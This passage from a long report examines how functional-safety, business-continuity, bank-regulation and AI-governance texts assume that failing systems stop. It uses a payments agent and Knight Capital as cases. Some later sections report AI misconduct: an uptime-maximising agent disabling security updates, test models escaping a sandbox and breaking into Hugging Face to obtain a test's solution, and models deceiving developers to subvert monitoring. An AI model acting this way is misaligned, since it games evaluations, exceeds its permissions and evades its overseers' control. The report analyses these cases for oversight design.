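- Class II: existing standards are not sufficient, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that close the gap.
- Class III: no known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently.

The report places deep learning models in class II or III. A general-purpose agent built on a large language model seems to belong in class III for any safety task, because nobody can specify in advance everything it should do.

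TR 5469 also grades how engineers use the technology, from automated decisions inside a safety-related system down to an AI component too isolated to affect the safety function. When the AI is that isolated, existing standards can apply whatever its class. For agents, this favours putting a conventional safety function around the AI rather than trying to certify the AI itself.

TR 5469 does not assume that AI components fail by stopping. It warns that classifiers "often fail silently by providing incorrect but confident outputs" and describes three designs for containing such failures. A monitor can switch to a simpler backup, a supervisor can restrict the AI to a known set of safe actions, or several AI components can vote.

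The safe state reappears in the backup design, where one option is a "failsafe null action (e.g. power-off)". For moving systems, TR 5469 adds the condition that the monitor must act while the safe state can still be reached. A car, for example, must detect a wall while it still has time to brake.

Standards bodies are turning this guidance into requirements. ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is a multi-part technical specification still in development. Comments on the committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026. In May 2026, the German standards body DIN still listed Part 1, which contains the requirements, as a project in its entry *Artificial intelligence*.

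A third edition of IEC 61508 is also close, and voting on its Part 1 ended on 13 November 2026. IEC (2026) describes the AI change as a clarification of scope, with related requirements limited to the hazard and risk analysis and references to outside guidance. In the draft that BSI released for comment, the standard applies to class I algorithms, and to class II algorithms in combination with TS 22440. That provision does not mention class III. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*), and until then the 2010 edition applies. A supplier who describes an AI agent as compliant with IEC 61508 should therefore be able to name the edition, the class, and the part of the product that the claim covers.

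### What is safe for an office or trading agent?

Functional safety is mainly about injury and damage to property or the environment. A company reviewing an agent that handles money can use functional safety methods but usually cannot claim the authority of the standards. The company also has to define a safe state for the agent, which usually involves more than switching it off.

For the payments agent, a workable safe state might be one where no new payments go out and unpaid invoices wait in a queue that a clerk can process. (Stopping halfway through a task creates separate problems.) This state is safe only for a while, because most suppliers can wait a day but employees will not wait a week for their wages. A framework should therefore specify each safe state and how long it remains safe.

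A trading agent may have no safe state in the usual sense. Suppose it holds £1 million of shares and has protected them by selling £1 million of futures, a position that gains value if the market falls. The agent begins to close both positions, but an operator halts it after it has sold the shares. The company now has only the futures position, so it is more exposed than before and will lose £20,000 if the market rises 2%.

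Programming the agent to sell everything before it stops would not solve this. A large sale can push the price down. The agent would also need correct prices and a correct record of its holdings, and one of those may be what went wrong. Cruise's pull-over had the same weakness. A person or a separate system with independent records is better placed to close the positions.

The other route in TR 5469, a supervisor that allows only safe actions, requires somebody to define which actions are safe. This is feasible for an agent whose only tool is a payment form with fields for the payee, account, amount and date. An agent with a web browser and a command line can take far more actions than anyone could list, and the same click may be harmless on one page and delete a customer's records on another.

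Engineers can still list the effects that matter, such as money leaving the company, data being lost or a message reaching a customer, and put limits where those effects occur. They do not need to foresee how the agent might cause them. The method carries over to that extent, but it leaves unlisted effects uncontrolled. TR 5469 also warns that simple limits can restrict an AI component so much that it merely imitates the limiter, leaving no reason to use the component.

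Even a complete list can allow the wrong action, because an action that is safe in general may be wrong in a particular case. If the payments agent had been allowed to pay only approved accounts, all its wrong payments would still have gone through, since each account belonged to a real supplier. Blocking them would have required a rule that checked each account against the supplier named on the invoice, using a copy of the bank details that the reorganisation had not affected.

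## Finding the assumption in continuity and financial resilience rules

A company whose AI agent handles money is more likely to work under continuity rules than under functional safety standards. Business continuity planning developed to deal with fires, floods and power cuts, which stop a service, so planners mainly ask how soon the service must be back. Financial regulators have since added rules on operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to keep its important services running through many kinds of disruption.

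Much of this field depends on three measures: the recovery time objective, the recovery point objective and the impact tolerance. A recovery point objective limits how much recent data a company may lose, measured in time. If the objective is one hour, the company must be able to restore its data to a point no more than an hour before the failure. In UK financial regulation, an impact tolerance is the most disruption to an important service that a firm can accept before the harm becomes intolerable.

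The recovery point objective works for the payments agent's crash, because an hourly backup gives the standby a recent list of invoices. It doesn't help with the wrong payments. Suppose the company backs up its supplier database every hour and keeps each copy for a week. By the eleventh day, all 168 copies contain the slipped row. The company has met its one-hour objective throughout but has no correct copy to restore.

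### What counts as a disruption

ISO 22301 (2019 edition) is the international standard for business continuity management. SP 800-34, last revised in 2010, is a contingency planning guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank regulators around the world, published its *Principles for Operational Resilience* in 2021. The UK's impact-tolerance rules took effect in 2022, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025.

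| Text | Event that starts the response | Quantity with a limit | What counts as recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 22301 | An "unplanned, negative deviation from the expected delivery" of products and services | Time before activities resume | Activities running again at a minimum capacity |
| NIST SP 800-34 | An unplanned event that leaves a system "inoperable" | Time a system can "remain unavailable", and age of the restored data | System and data tested, normal operation resumed |
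| Basel principles | Disruption to a critical operation, from any type of operational risk | Each bank's own "tolerance for disruption" | Critical operations running |
| UK rules | Disruption to an important business service | "A length of time in addition to any other relevant metrics" | Service back within its tolerance |
| DORA | Harm to the "availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data", or to services | Recovery time and recovery point for each function | Service back and data reconciled |

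NIST's guide comes closest to a pure fail-stop assumption. The wrong payments never made the agent inoperable, so they would not trigger the guide's response. NIST leaves attacks to a separate cyber incident plan for malicious acts such as unauthorised changes to data. Neither plan covers an agent that makes unintentional errors with valid permissions.

ISO 22301 defines disruption broadly enough to include the wrong payments, since the suppliers expected money and did not get it, but its time limits are narrower. A company must work out when the harm from "not resuming activities" would become unacceptable, then set a time frame for resuming them. It is unclear how to apply that calculation to an activity that never stopped. A company could satisfy an auditor on this point without asking how long it could tolerate an agent paying the wrong people.

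The UK definition requires a time metric and lets the firm decide which other metrics are relevant. A bank could add a monetary limit, such as £200,000 sent to wrong accounts. If its tolerance for payments is only "24 hours", it may conclude that eleven days of wrong payments stayed within the limit, because the payment service was available throughout. The regulators clearly had more than outages in mind. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) lists "corruption, deletion or manipulation" of critical data among the scenarios firms should consider in their tests. It also does not expect a firm to return to within its tolerance if doing so would increase the risk of harm. A reviewer should compare the firm's scenarios with its metrics, since a test of corrupted data proves little if the firm measures only downtime.

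These texts give less detail on how anyone learns of the event. NIST's procedure begins with notifying staff and assessing the outage, so it assumes somebody has already noticed the outage. DORA is stricter, requiring financial firms to have mechanisms that promptly detect "anomalous activities". The usual safe state is a working alternative, such as a second site or clerks with a manual procedure.

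### Basel's event types

The Basel Committee defines operational resilience as a bank's ability to "deliver critical operations through disruption", which on its own suggests a concern with interruption. The committee's framework for operational risk is broader, covering losses from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems". Banks sort those losses into seven event types. Outages fall under business disruption and system failures, while failed transaction processing falls under execution, delivery and process management. Examples of the latter include data entry errors, "model / system misoperation" and failures in maintaining reference data.

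A bank could file the eleven days of wrong payments under that last heading with almost no interpretation. The framework also measures the event in money lost, which suits wrong action better than hours do. However, banks use these records to account for past losses and, in many countries, to calculate how much capital they must hold. A loss enters the register only after someone has discovered it, so the category does not help a bank stop wrong payments sooner. But a reviewer can search the loss register for wrong actions that the outage log will not contain.

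### Data integrity in DORA

DORA is the clearest evidence against the claim that continuity rules assume systems fail by stopping. Its definition of an incident includes harm to data integrity, and its criteria for classifying incidents include data losses and economic impact as well as downtime.

Suppose an EU bank used the payments agent for its clients' payments. Under the detailed criteria, an incident that affects critical services is major if it crosses two thresholds from a list. The list includes a duration of more than 24 hours, counted from when the incident occurred, and costs and losses above €100,000. Eleven days of wrong payments would cross the first threshold, and compensation to clients could easily cross the second, which would make the incident major even with no downtime.

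DORA also requires a firm recovering from an incident to check and reconcile its data so that they remain accurate and consistent between systems. A bank that restarted the agent without correcting its ledger would not meet this requirement.

DORA defines an incident as an event that "compromises the security" of network and information systems, and its integrity criterion refers to "non-authorised" modification of data. A bank might argue that these terms exclude changes its agent made with valid credentials and permission. That reading seems strained, since EU law uses "security" here to include resisting any event that damages data or services, but a reviewer should check whether the bank's own incident procedure has adopted it.

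The reporting deadline is the other complication. The bank must send a first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. Both periods start only once the bank knows about the incident, so it could meet every deadline even if the incident had gone unnoticed for eleven days.

### Model-risk guidance and the agents it leaves out

Long-standing guidance from US bank supervisors is mainly about wrong model output. In the 2011 version, SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve defined model risk as possible harm from decisions based on "incorrect or misused model outputs". A credit-scoring model that scores borrowers wrongly for a year can do a bank far more damage than one that crashes.

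The agencies replaced that guidance in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) keeps the emphasis on wrong output. It describes "outcomes analysis", in which a bank compares a model's output with what happened. If the errors exceed the bank's own thresholds, the bank may have to adjust or rebuild the model. For the payments agent, this would mean comparing the invoices marked as paid with the money suppliers received, and the first comparison would have exposed the slipped row.

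A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes deterministic, rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so replacing the agent with a conventional payment program would not bring the task under the guidance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates US national banks, adds in its bulletin that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow the guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also announced that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

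Even without the footnote, the guidance would be an imperfect fit for an agent that sends payments. It defines a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates, and it attributes harm to decisions based on those estimates. A payment is not an estimate, and when an agent sends one, there may be no separate decision at which a person could question the output.

On 4 November 2026 the OCC brought agents at least partly under supervision by issuing a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for artificial intelligence, and the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. Its wording covers wrong action, because it directs examiners to the consequences of an output or action that is "not fit for purpose", and to a bank's ability to detect, contain, recover from and remediate an agent's failures (OCC, 2026).

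The framework also relates controls to a system's consequences rather than its technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may present more risk than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. This principle suits the payments agent, which does routine work but can make expensive mistakes. However, the considerations are illustrative, and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the framework does not establish supervisory expectations for banks. The framework gives a bank useful questions, but citing it does not show that the bank meets a standard.

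### Knight Capital and the market access rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule to guard against wrong action in November 2010, well before the current concern about AI agents. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges. A broker must have controls that block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, break limits on price or size, or look like duplicates. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

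Under this rule, an order that breaks a limit on money, price or quantity triggers the response, even if every system appears healthy. The control acts before the order reaches the market, so it does not depend on a person noticing a problem.

Knight Capital was subject to the rule on 1 August 2012 but lacked adequate controls, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accounted for roughly a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router's servers still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step elsewhere in the code and did not retest the function.

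In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the software switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth. Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, a Knight system sent staff 97 automated emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. By the definition used here, this was a silent failure even though staff received the emails.

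When trading began, the seven updated servers worked correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer counted the completed trades. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router. In 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of market orders, which resulted in more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unintended purchases and about $3.15 billion of unintended sales, and lost more than $460 million.

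Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up when the market opened. But the monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Many of the trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, which Knight had not linked to any control that could block an order. Knight also had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

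Knight's engineers looked for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Those servers then began running Power Peg too.

Removing a recent change is a normal response when a new release causes an outage, but it assumes the previous version is safe, and Knight's previous version contained the defect. When a system has crashed, a mistaken repair may only prolong the outage. Knight's system was still running, so the repair multiplied the wrong orders. Disconnecting the router first would have been safer, and the SEC concluded that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Even then, Knight would still have held the positions it had already built up.

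A disaster recovery test had caused Knight a smaller loss, of nearly $7.5 million, in October 2011. Knight used test data over a weekend, and one trading desk mistakenly kept using them to generate price quotes on Monday morning. Knight then added a check of the test data to its disaster recovery checklist and made two changes to the system involved, but did not examine its wider protection against wrong orders. Organisations that rehearse an agent's recovery could make the same mistake if the agent returns to work with rehearsal data.

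Knight had reviewed its controls against the rule and concluded that it complied. The reviewers mostly listed the controls and confirmed that each one worked. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, which is a more useful way to review a framework. Knight settled for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

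Limits like these also work well for agents that move money, but they catch only actions that look wrong because of their size, price or repetition. A duplicate check could have stopped the payments agent when it began paying invoices twice, but it would have missed the payments to the wrong suppliers, because each was for an ordinary amount and went out once.

### The dispute over recovery targets

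Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount* that banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI's risks. Much of what regulators said publicly was about AI-enabled attacks. In May 2026, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury said that firms should be able to recover from disruption quickly. In July, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the European Central Bank asked the biggest banks for action plans on AI-related cyber attacks by the end of October. *When machines attack* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, also deals with attacks.

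Andrew Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors risks to the global financial system. In a letter to G20 ministers, he called on firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption" across several firms or shared technology (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). Recovery time is a reasonable measure for an attack that takes systems down, but it is much less informative for an attack that alters records or for mistakes made by a bank's own agent.

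Other statements did address agents. The FSB warned in June that autonomous AI brings risks that can "materialise at great speed", according to The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). In October, a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), described a call for firms to set risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. Such triggers can prevent wrong actions, but firms still need a plan for those that get through.

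In Risk and Resilience Hub's *What Your BIA Misses When AI Is in the Critical Path* (2026), Saúl Varela examines business impact analysis (BIA), in which a company identifies its critical activities and sets recovery targets for them. He argues that one of these targets, the recovery time objective, "becomes meaningless" when an AI system is available but wrong. Restoring the system shows that it is running, but its model, data or instructions may have changed since the company last had reason to trust it.

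Varela also points out that manual fallback procedures assume the automated system was right until it stopped. If its output was wrong for days beforehand, staff who take over will inherit the errors. This is the strongest part of the argument. At the payments company, for example, clerks who suspended the agent and paid invoices by hand would use the same bank details as the agent and treat every invoice marked as paid as settled.

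He recommends that a company record the last trusted state of each AI system, name a person with authority to suspend it, and rehearse a case in which the system runs normally while its output is wrong. He also suggests asking how the company would know if the output had been incorrect for 24 hours.

Varela advises financial institutions and other firms on this subject and has published his own method for it, so he has an interest in finding existing practice inadequate. So does the consultancy PwC, which sells similar work and says in *Rising to the AI resilience challenge* (2026) that traditional incident models are not designed for AI systems that degrade silently. Neither article gives data on how often this happens. Galletti (2026) likewise warns in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that an agent's unexpected actions can be hard to spot and that the problems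 compound if it keeps working.

Parts of Varela's case go too far. A recovery time objective is still meaningful when an agent crashes, and agents do crash. Varela attributes much of the problem to AI systems giving different answers to the same input, but the slipped row would have caused the same error in an ordinary payment program, and Knight's router was conventional software. He acknowledges that systems were available but wrong before AI, but he gives no evidence for his claim that AI turns this from an edge case into the common case.

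*Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), published by Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, is more conservative. In a foreword, DFSA chief executive Mark Steward writes that existing frameworks for cybersecurity, operational resilience and third-party risk "remain relevant", but he leaves open whether AI has changed enough to require different assumptions or new ways of testing them. In a second foreword, Bryan Zhang of the Cambridge initiative that worked on the paper says the goal is "trusted recovery", which means restoring critical operations with confidence in identities, systems, data and transaction records. He says restoring service alone is not enough. The paper is for discussion and is not DFSA policy, so firms cannot treat it as a requirement.

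The two positions overlap. Varela also wants to adapt continuity methods instead of discarding them, and neither side accepts a restart as sufficient proof of recovery. DORA's reconciliation requirement already covers part of what Zhang describes. The two sides disagree about how much has to change, which probably depends on the framework. A company that follows NIST's guide needs a new trigger for its response, while a UK bank can add a second metric to an existing impact tolerance.

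"Trusted" also needs a definition before anyone can test for it. Before letting the payments agent send another payment, the company might require the bank statement, the ledger and the suppliers' records of receipts to agree for all eleven days.

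## Finding the assumption in AI governance documents

AI governance documents are the laws, voluntary frameworks and official guidance on how organisations should build and use AI. Their drafters worried about systems that discriminate, mislead people or exceed their instructions, so these texts rarely assume that a failing system simply stops. They differ mainly in how they expect anyone to find out that it has failed, and three positions appear:

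- Failure is an outage, and the remedy is a backup.
- Failure is misbehaviour that a person will notice and stop. The remedy is a stop button and somebody with the authority to press it.
- Failure is misbehaviour that the organisation must detect by stated means, such as comparing an agent's reports with independent records.

Different clauses in the same document can rest on different assumptions, so a reviewer should classify each clause separately. If a clause gives someone the power to intervene, the reviewer should look for the signal that would prompt that person to act.

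### Backups and fail-safe plans

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. These are AI systems in regulated products and systems for listed uses such as employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Paying suppliers' invoices does not obviously fit any listed use, so the payments agent would probably not face these requirements. Suppose the same company has a second agent to screen job applications. Someone redesigns the application form, and the agent starts reading each applicant's years of experience from the wrong box. It rejects good candidates for eleven days, and every rejection looks ordinary.

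*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". Systems may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". A backup helps during an outage, but a standby copy of the screening agent would repeat the original's error because it would also read the wrong box.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text, fail-safe plans include mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its own operation when it meets certain anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries. Such mechanisms in effect make the system fail-stop, but designers must build a way to detect these conditions as well as a way to halt. The screening agent would stop only if it crossed a boundary its designers had set, such as a rejection rate far above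 last month's. The Act offers fail-safe plans as one option and does not require them.

Other parts of Article 15 deal directly with wrong output, so quoting only the backup clause would misrepresent the article. Providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, must state each system's accuracy in its instructions. If a system keeps learning in use, they must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased output becomes later input.

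Signals designed for outages also appear in guidance on agents. In June 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which sets technology standards for the Australian government, announced an addendum on agentic AI. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Monitor* page requires government agencies to monitor continuously and lists what the monitoring may include. Some items concern conduct, such as whether an agent obeys a ban on deleting audit logs. Others are alerts for high processor use or slow responses, and checks on error messages from failed tools. An agency that chose only this second group would learn little more than whether the agent was running. The payments agent made errors for eleven days while using a normal amount of computing power and receiving no error messages.

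### Waiting for a person to notice

Under *Article 14* of the AI Act (European Commission), the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. They must also be able to override or reverse its output. For the screening agent, this power matters more than the button, because stopping the agent doesn't help the applicants it has already rejected.

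Article 14 requires that overseers be able to monitor the system to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and to remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output. But it does not specify what they should compare the output with. A provider might supply a dashboard of applications received, accepted and rejected, and a recruiter could watch it for eleven days without seeing anything wrong. Re-reading a sample of rejected applications each week would soon expose the wrong box, but Article 14 does not require this.

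It does prescribe a detector for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) takes a similar position. It calls for systems to be able to "fail safely", particularly when they operate beyond the limits of their knowledge. It also calls for organisations to assign responsibility for disengaging or deactivating systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. This wording covers wrong action, since both agents produced results inconsistent with their intended use from the first day. NIST expects organisations to monitor systems in operation but lets them choose the method, so somebody still has to discover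 the inconsistency. The condition about knowledge limits would not have helped with either agent, because the wrong data looked normal.

Australia's addendum has the same kind of provision. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *Whole of AI lifecycle* page requires agencies to keep a person "in the loop", which usually means that the person approves actions before they happen, or "on the loop", which usually means that the person watches and can step in. The DTA's *Design* page requires agencies to set minimum technical requirements for kill switches and to link the switches to operational controls. A kill switch would have stopped the wrong payments on the first day if somebody had known to use it.

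### Naming the detector

Six cyber-security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026). They advise organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency.

The agencies' examples show why they don't trust ordinary signals. In one scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and approves payments under the agent's identity. The audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection. In another, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots. A company that judged this agent by availability would be rewarding it for disabling the updates. The agencies also warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

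The guidance therefore names several detectors:

- independent monitoring systems that compare the agent's reports with system logs;
- alerts when the agent's behaviour differs from its stated intentions;
- a comparison of its current objectives with an approved baseline before it acts;
- confirmation of critical parts of its output against multiple sources.

It also protects the evidence these checks need. Agents should have no write access to logs, and a person should review any request to delete logs.

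In the payments agent case, whether a check finds the error depends on which records it compares. The agent's report and the bank's log show the same receiving account for each payment, so comparing them does not reveal the error. The agent also said it intended to pay suppliers, did pay suppliers, and never changed its objective. Checking the account number against a second source would expose the error only if that source was the invoice itself or the supplier's own confirmation. Once a reviewer has found a named detector, the next step is to trace the source of each record it compares.

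Under the guidance, agents also stop by default and escalate to human reviewers "in uncertain scenarios". This is meant to make the agent fail-stop, but it works only if the agent recognises that it is uncertain. The payments agent found one account number for each supplier, so it had no reason to stop. The agencies are stricter about high-impact actions, for which they say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when a person must give approval.

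This is all advice, without thresholds or frequencies that an auditor could check. The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Sending the company's money is hard to describe that way, so a company that cites the guidance in support of its payments agent would have to explain why the task qualifies.

Australia's addendum contains a more specific test. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluate* page, agencies must evaluate how agents use their tools, including whether the parameters they pass are accurate. For the payments agent, a bank account number is one of those parameters. The page also describes ground-truth evaluation, which compares an agent's results with a prepared set of correct answers. This would work for the payments agent if it used the live supplier database during the test and the correct answers came from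 another source, but an agent tested on a copy of the database made before the reorganisation would get every answer right.

The addendum also calls for agents to assess their own output. If the payments agent checked each payment by looking up the supplier again, it would approve every one.

### Limits and recovery

These documents give less detail on what an organisation must keep within limits and when it has recovered.

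| Text | Quantity with a limit | Safe state | What counts as recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Accuracy, at the level the provider declares | A halt "in a safe state", left to the provider to define | Wrong output reversed, and corrective action after a serious incident |
| NIST framework | Risk, within the organisation's own tolerance | System disengaged or deactivated | Left to the organisation's recovery plan |
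| Five Eyes guidance | The agent's permissions and use of resources, without figures | Agent stopped and the matter passed to a person | Agent returned to "known-good" behaviour |
| Australian addendum | The agent's permitted scope, without figures | Agent halted by a kill switch | "Last known safe state" restored |

Declared accuracy is the only one of these limits that measures wrong output directly, and an average can hide a short period of complete failure. Suppose the provider declares 95% accuracy for the screening agent, which normally gets 1% of decisions wrong. If the agent handles the same number of applications every day and gets every decision wrong for eleven days, those days add about 3 percentage points to the year's error rate, and accuracy for the year is still about 96%. A limit on accuracy therefore needs to be measured over a period short enough to match the harm, such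 as a day or a week.

None of the limits in the table covers detection latency. An organisation could stay within all of them while an agent's errors remained undiscovered for months.

Returning to an earlier version works well when a change to the agent caused the problem, but the payments agent never changed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend building reversibility into agents' work, but software alone can't recall money that a stranger has already received. DORA's reconciliation requirement is more useful here because it deals with the records the agent left.

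### Reporting conduct and reporting harm

Incident-reporting laws have to define which failures the authorities need to know about. Some definitions depend on what the AI system did, and others on the harm that followed.

The AI Act depends on harm. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

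- death or serious harm to health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "malfunction" broadly, to include problems such as misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, unexpected behaviour and temporary downtime. Only the last of these is an outage. The guidance also covers indirect harm, such as when a doctor relies on a wrong analysis of a scan.

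The screening agent clearly malfunctioned, but the company might not have to report it. The draft limits the fundamental-rights category to significant, large-scale interference, such as a recruitment system that excludes people by gender or ethnicity. The failure probably wouldn't qualify if the wrong box produced roughly random rejections. It could qualify if the box recorded career breaks, because the agent might then reject many more women than men.

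For critical infrastructure, the draft treats a disruption as irreversible if it corrupts essential records, including financial transactions, beyond reliable reconstruction. This would cover a system that ran without interruption while it ruined the records. The draft's test for property requires that damage prevent the property from serving its purpose and exceed 5% of the purchase price. That test fits a broken machine better than a payment of £40,000 to the wrong account.

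Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement affecting people in several EU countries. These periods start when the provider or the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident so, as with DORA's deadlines, a failure that nobody notices has no reporting deadline.

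Article 73 also conflicts with the usual response to an outage, which is to restart the system or reinstall an earlier version as quickly as possible. Until it has informed the authorities, a provider investigating an incident must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. The draft guidance mentions software updates, configuration changes, overwritten data and modified logs. Recovery plans for high-risk systems should therefore include a step to preserve evidence before repairs begin.

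California's law on the most powerful AI models combines harm and conduct. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier" models, defined as general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. A developer must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or their modification or theft, if this results in death or injury;
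- harm from a catastrophic risk, a category that starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

Deception is the only category that depends on the model's conduct without requiring harm, and it counts only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a model deceives its developer successfully, the developer may never report it. The law requires large developers to explain how they identify critical safety incidents but does not prescribe a method.

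A 2026 incident shows how narrow the definition is. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models with their usual safeguards deliberately switched off. The models exploited an unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, to get the test's solution. The directorate's account mentions no death or injury, so the categories that require harm would not apply. The deception category might not apply either, because exploiting a software flaw isn't obviously deception of the developer. In response, the directorate warned organisations not to assume that agents will always behave as intended, and recommended live monitoring, alerts for anomalous behaviour and a means of halting the agent.

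New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. In the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025, the definition of a safety incident depended more on the model's conduct than California's does. It included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, if this was demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law, so a reviewer should check the definition in the amended act, not in summaries of the 2025 bill.

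Neither state's law was written for the payments agent. Even if the agent ran on a frontier model, eleven days of mistakes with suppliers' money would involve no deception and would fall far below California's threshold for catastrophic harm.

### Which EU duties apply now

The high-risk duties described above do not yet bind providers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the amended *Article 113*, Articles 14 and 15 apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

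The start date for incident reporting is less clear. The amendments did not postpone the chapter containing Article 73, and *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, explains that dates the amendments did not address remain unchanged, which suggests August 2026. But *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the same 2027 and 2028 dates for reporting as for the other high-risk duties. The later dates seem more workable, because the amendments postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. The bank also still lists the Commission's reporting guidance as a draft, although the Act required it by August 2025.

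Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, under a chapter that took effect in August 2025. A company that only uses an agent built on such a model does not have this duty, and it can't count on the model's provider to report the agent's mistakes.

### Asking the model to stop itself

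Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, tries to make the model itself stop by instructing it to fail a task rather than work around a rule. If OpenAI's models had followed such an instruction in the hacking test, they would have reported that they could not finish without leaving the test environment.

The instruction resembles the "halt on failure" property of Schneider's fail-stop processor, but no separate processors trigger the halt. The model that might be misbehaving has to recognise and follow the rule by itself. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when THE Journal, an education technology publication, reported on it that month.

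Even a model that always followed the instruction would need to report to someone that it had failed the task. Otherwise it would be at best fail-silent, and its owner might assume the work was done. The instruction also covers only failures in which the model encounters a rule. The payments agent broke no rule it could detect, so it would have kept paying the wrong suppliers. A supplier that relies on such an instruction should be able to show how often the model follows it and who is notified when a task fails.

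## Listing the ways an agent can fail while running

A check catches only certain kinds of error, so a plan to detect "agent errors" is hard to test until someone lists them. Each of the six entries below includes an example for the payments agent and a question for the agent's owner.

| Failure | What the payments agent might do | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | Cancel an invoice that it should have paid | What checks that the action suits the case? |
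| Right action on the wrong object | Pay the correct amount into another supplier's account | Which independent record identifies the object? |
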